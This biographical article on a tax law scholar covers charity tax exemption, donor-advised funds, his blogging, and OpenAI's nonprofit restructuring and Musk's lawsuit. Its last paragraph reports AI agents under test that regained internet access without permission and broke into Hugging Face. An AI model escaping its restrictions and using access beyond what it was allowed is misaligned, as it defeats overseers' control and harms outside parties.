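The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption under the public policy doctrine. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine's use against a university that forbade interracial dating, even though the ban was based on religious belief.

Brunson read the decision as giving the IRS "virtually unlimited discretion" over charities that violate fundamental public policy or act illegally, but he thought a single bad act was not enough to justify revocation. All three branches of government had worked for decades against racial discrimination in education, and that discrimination had a pervasive influence on the educational system. Endorsing a candidate does not usually have such influence, so Brunson would not normally revoke a charity's exemption for it.

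Brunson and the tax scholar David Herzig wrote two articles on tax exemption and discrimination, *Tax Exemption, Public Policy, and Discriminatory Fraternities* (2015) and *A Diachronic Approach to Bob Jones University* (2017). The second is about religious exemptions after *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the Supreme Court recognized a right to same-sex marriage. At oral argument, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether a college that opposed same-sex marriage could lose its tax exemption, as Bob Jones University had. The government's lawyer said it would be an issue.

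Brunson and Herzig also argued in 2017 that tax exemption itself is not a subsidy. They reasoned that one purpose of the corporate income tax is to reach shareholders' income that might otherwise go untaxed, and charities have no shareholders. If they are right, revoking a charity's exemption does not withdraw government support, but ending its donors' deductions does. Other scholars, including Donald Tobin, regard both the exemption and the deduction as subsidies.

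Brunson examined an extreme case in *Addressing Hate: Georgia, the IRS, and the Ku Klux Klan* (2021). The Klan's national organization had dissolved in 1944 after the federal government claimed $685,000 in back taxes.

Critics of the public policy doctrine fear that officials will use it to punish unpopular views. In 2025 President Trump threatened Harvard's tax exemption, accusing the university of promoting political and ideological "Sickness". *Symmetry and Speech* (2026), a law review article, argues that this and similar threats against other nonprofits violate the First Amendment. The government has since proposed rules that would deny exemption to private schools with race-based policies, including policies meant to promote diversity. According to Shaw's *Officials, law firms, oppose proposed private school exemption rules* (2026), House Democrats, state attorneys general and law firms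 asked the government to withdraw or narrow the rules.

The limits that Brunson found in *Bob Jones* offer a partial answer, because a president's dislike of a university is not a policy that all three branches have pursued for decades. But a charity may have to wait for a court to say so, and the threat alone can frighten off donors. The limits also give less protection against the proposed school rules, because supporters can present the rules as part of the same long campaign against racial discrimination.

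### Donor-advised funds and the charitable deduction

The law grants the charitable deduction when a donor makes a gift, before anyone knows how the charity will use the money. Donor-advised funds can make the delay between the deduction and the use of the money much longer. A donor gives money to an account at a charity, deducts it at once and recommends grants to other charities later. Federal law sets no deadline for the grants, so a donor in the top bracket who put $100,000 into such an account in 2020 could save $37,000 in tax that year even if the money did not reach a working charity until 2030.

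Brunson's *"I'd Gladly Pay You Tuesday for a [Tax Deduction] Today"* (2020) examines the delay between a donor's tax deduction for giving to a donor-advised fund and the fund's payment to charity. He described the charitable deduction as both a significant subsidy and a significant loss of federal revenue. Defenders of the funds reply that, taken together, they pay out a larger share of their assets each year than the roughly 5% required of private foundations, although individual accounts can still pay out nothing for years.

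The charitable deduction benefits some donors more than others. Brunson presented *Black Charity Without Subsidy* at a Washington conference on race and the federal income tax in February 2023, according to his Loyola University Chicago School of Law curriculum vitae. At that time, only taxpayers who itemized could deduct gifts to charity. A $1,000 gift saved an itemizer in the top bracket $370 and saved a donor who did not itemize nothing. After a 2017 tax law, the share of taxpayers who itemized fell from about 26% to 9%. Yet total charitable deductions rose from just over $190 billion in 2019 to almost $205 billion in 2020, while the number of people claiming them fell by 12.6%.

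## Tax blogging and commentary on OpenAI

Brunson began blogging about tax in 2013 on his own site. His first post was about Senator Rand Paul and the Marketplace Fairness Act, a bill to let states make out-of-state online sellers collect sales tax. About 40 posts followed over three years. In a farewell post, *So Long, Farewell …* (2016), Brunson said a solo tax blog had been hard to maintain and told readers to follow him to a new group blog, The Surly Subgroup.

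### The Surly Subgroup

Professors from several law schools launched the blog The Surly Subgroup on April 18, 2016, after coming up with the idea at that year's Critical Tax Conference at Tulane Law School. Brunson and Tulane's Shu-Yi Oei organized it, and the first contributors included three scholars whose work overlaps with Brunson's: David Herzig, Philip Hackney and Benjamin Leff. Hackney had spent five years working on exempt organizations in the IRS chief counsel's office. In an introductory post, Brunson wrote that he had entered college to study saxophone performance and had not known tax law existed until law school.

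The name is a tax lawyers' pun on "SRLY subgroup". A group of companies that files a single tax return can usually deduct one member's losses from another's profits, but a Treasury regulation restricts losses from a "separate return limitation year", or SRLY, which is generally a year before the member joined. If a company with $100 of old losses joins a profitable group and earns $30 in its first year there, the group can deduct only $30 of the old losses that year, however much the other members earn. A SRLY subgroup is, roughly, a set of companies that joined the group together and can pool their income under this limit.

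The blog published 206 posts in its first year and drew readers from 140 countries, according to The Surly Subgroup (2017). Many of its subjects came from the 2016 election, including candidates' tax returns and the Trump and Clinton foundations.

Brunson often began his posts with something readers might see in everyday life. One post rebutted a cartoon circulating on Facebook, which claimed that undocumented immigrants were better off than legal residents because of taxes. He classed the post as being about the difference between marginal and effective tax rates. The marginal rate is the rate on a person's next dollar of income, and the effective rate is total tax divided by total income. In 2017, a single person with $50,000 of taxable income had a marginal rate of 25% but owed about $8,239, or 16.5% of that income.

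In another post, Brunson described calling back a telephone scammer who claimed to represent the IRS. Brunson gave the name Carlos Danger and an invented Social Security number, and the scammer told him he owed $9,700 in back taxes.

### Two posts from 2017

In 2017, an article on the conservative news site Free Beacon accused the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights charity, of keeping money in offshore funds and bank accounts, spending too much on fundraising, overpaying its executives and spending too little on its mission. Brunson replied on The Surly Subgroup that the article at best misunderstood the center's finances and at worst was "flagrantly wrong". He did not usually write fact checks, but he thought these accusations sounded plausible enough to need an explanation.

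The offshore charge concerned a practice Brunson knew well. His 2012 article on blocker corporations had examined why charities lawfully invest through tax havens, though that research is more relevant to the investment funds than to the bank accounts. The other three charges depend on figures that most charities must publish in an annual return, but those figures alone are not enough to determine how much fundraising is too much.

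The other post, from May 2017, concerned President Trump's executive order on free speech and religious liberty. Many people had expected the order to stop the IRS from enforcing the campaigning prohibition against religious organizations. Leff had already explained on the blog that the order's wording might only restate existing practice. Brunson instead asked whether anyone could challenge the order in court.

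He identified two hurdles: standing, which he had described as an obstacle in his 2016 article on the prohibition, and the wide discretion that courts give agencies over which violations to pursue. He added that the administration might have accidentally lowered both. The American Civil Liberties Union had announced a suit but dropped the idea after reading the order. The Freedom From Religion Foundation, which had lost its parsonage case on standing in 2014, went ahead. Brunson corrected the post, leaving the old name visible but crossed out.

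Visits to museums and national parks inspired some of Brunson's posts. A moonshine still in the Great Smoky Mountains prompted one, and a cartoon about hatmaking at Grand Portage National Monument prompted another. In the summer of 2017, he saw an exhibit touching on taxes at the Birmingham Civil Rights Institute in Alabama and wrote "The IRS vs. the KKK". His article on the same subject, "Addressing Hate", came out four years later.

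Brunson has also written for the public with Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law. After an earlier call by Trump to revoke the tax exemptions of colleges and universities, they explained the legal limits on such pressure, including a 1998 law that forbids federal officials to tell the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer. Fortune cited Brunson and Aprill in its coverage of the threat to Harvard.

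### OpenAI and the law of charitable assets

Aprill and Leff both later wrote about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They addressed the largest recent dispute in the law of tax-exempt organizations, which is Brunson's field, but their arguments don't indicate what he thinks about the company.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a section 501(c)(3) organization incorporated in Delaware. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* recounts how its board later decided that gifts and grants would not pay for its work and created a structure that could take private investment. The nonprofit controlled a for-profit business and capped what investors could earn from it. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in February 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Leff used the suit to ask whether Microsoft's part in changes to OpenAI's board in November 2023 had violated nonprofit law,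 and whether nonprofits can be monitored under that law.

A charity's board can change its plans, but the property the charity already holds must stay devoted to charitable purposes. For example, if a charity has raised $10 million for medical research, its directors cannot amend the charter and divide the money among themselves.

The ban on private inurement stops insiders from taking a charity's earnings in less obvious ways. Suppose a charity sells a building worth $10 million to one of its directors for $6 million. The director has received an excess benefit of $4 million and owes a 25% tax on it, or $1 million. A director who does not return the benefit in time owes a further 200% tax, or $8 million. A related rule limits private benefit to anyone, including outside investors. Samuel Handwerger of the University of Maryland called these "old, sleepy rules" in *Musk-OpenAI Trial Puts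 Nonprofit Law in Spotlight* (2026), from the university's Smith School of Business.

When a nonprofit or its business becomes for-profit, the charity must receive fair market value for what it gives up. California's attorney general oversaw one of the largest such conversions in the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California paid $3.2 billion to establish two health foundations. Aprill, Jill Horwitz and Rose Chan Loui recalled the case in a 2024 article carried by the Omaha Daily Record. Critics of these health care conversions noted that investors made even larger gains soon afterward, which suggests that a price regulators accept can still turn out to be too low.

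Enforcing these rules is mostly a job for state attorneys general. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax scholar at Yeshiva University, told Fortune (2024) that donors have little recourse in court once they have given their money. A month later he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI should worry more about the conversion than about Musk's lawsuit.

### Could OpenAI convert?

For months, OpenAI pursued a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. In February 2025, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that the law lets a charity abandon the purposes governing its assets only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI faced none. They also argued that the nonprofit had to receive fair market value, become independent of the company, and keep its purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level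 abilities) benefits humanity.

Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, was more relaxed. In *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions*, he treated the transaction as a sale by the charity to a new owner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the nonprofit's board and would reportedly own part of the buyer. Jones concluded only that Altman and anyone else with an interest should stay out of the charity's side of the deal. He thought the conversion would probably survive challenges under federal tax law and state law if disinterested directors made the decision and experts valued the assets.

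Jones's two steps deal with inurement and price, but not with the objection about purpose. A charity that sells a hospital can spend the proceeds on health care elsewhere, so money is a reasonable substitute for the building. OpenAI's nonprofit existed to steer the development of a technology, and its main means of doing so was control of the leading company. No grant budget is an obvious replacement for that control, so Chan Loui and Horwitz have the stronger argument on this point, even if Jones is right that a sale at a fair price can be lawful.

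In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. It proposed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns.

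Critics had petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene, and OpenAI's lawyers answered them in a 13-page letter on May 15. OpenAI (2025) denied that it had breached any "purported charitable trust" or violated the terms of its tax exemption, and it argued that the petition's sweeping remedies were unjustified in any case. It said the critics' legal arguments failed when the facts were fairly described and echoed those of its competitors. The last point has some force against Musk, who owns a rival AI company, but a competitor can still be right about charity law. The news site Obsolete, which obtained the letter, thought it showed that OpenAI most feared anything that might slow its fundraising.

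That September, the nonprofit's chair announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would also receive a stake in the new corporation worth more than $100 billion.

### The October 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, signed agreements with OpenAI accepting its new structure. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on whether the company adhered to its charitable mission, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. In an interview on 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the conversion, discussed whether the committee would use its powers.

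The foundation received 26% of the corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion at a company valuation of $500 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if the company's value grows tenfold over 15 years, to roughly $5 trillion. In exchange, it gave up its right to profits above the investors' caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had been badly underpaid.

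A simplified example, which leaves out the warrant, shows why the price is so hard to judge. Suppose the old caps limited all investors to a combined $100 billion.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $39 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit gains from the exchange if profits stay below about $135 billion and loses if they go higher. Fair value therefore depends on how likely enormous profits are, and appraisers have no similar company for comparison. People who take OpenAI's ambitions most seriously have the strongest reason to think the nonprofit gave up too much.

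Other critics worry more about the foundation's independence than about the price. The foundation and the company share all but one of their board members, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits monitoring OpenAI, asked whether the foundation is a true one or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Aprill explained why the foundation, despite its new name, still qualifies as a public charity rather than a private foundation under tax law. It is therefore not subject to the 5% payout rule for private foundations, which on $130 billion would come to about $6.5 billion a year.

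### Musk's trial

Musk's suit reached a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Only two of its 26 original claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Tech Brew (2026). Musk said he had given $38 million on assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and his lawyers accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity.

The trust claim depended on the terms of Musk's donation, not only on whether OpenAI had changed its plans. A charity's board usually decides how to use a gift made for the charity's general work, but a gift made on specific terms can bind the charity to them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), Musk conceded under questioning that no contract set the terms of the donation. He had relied on his understanding of the mission and on the corporate charter, testifying, "If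 you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit."

On May 18, the nine jurors rejected the case in less than two hours, finding unanimously that Musk had sued too late. As Murray and Andhov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission or whether Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves. Philanthropy Roundtable, in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, regretted that the verdict left donors' rights unsettled. A ruling on the merits might have clarified how far a charter protects a donor who has no contract.

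The attorneys general can still enforce their agreements, and an incident in 2026 gave critics a reason to ask them to do so. AI agents that OpenAI was testing regained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. In a September update, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that the nonprofit had kept full control over decisions about testing, supervising and restarting such models, and must answer for them.
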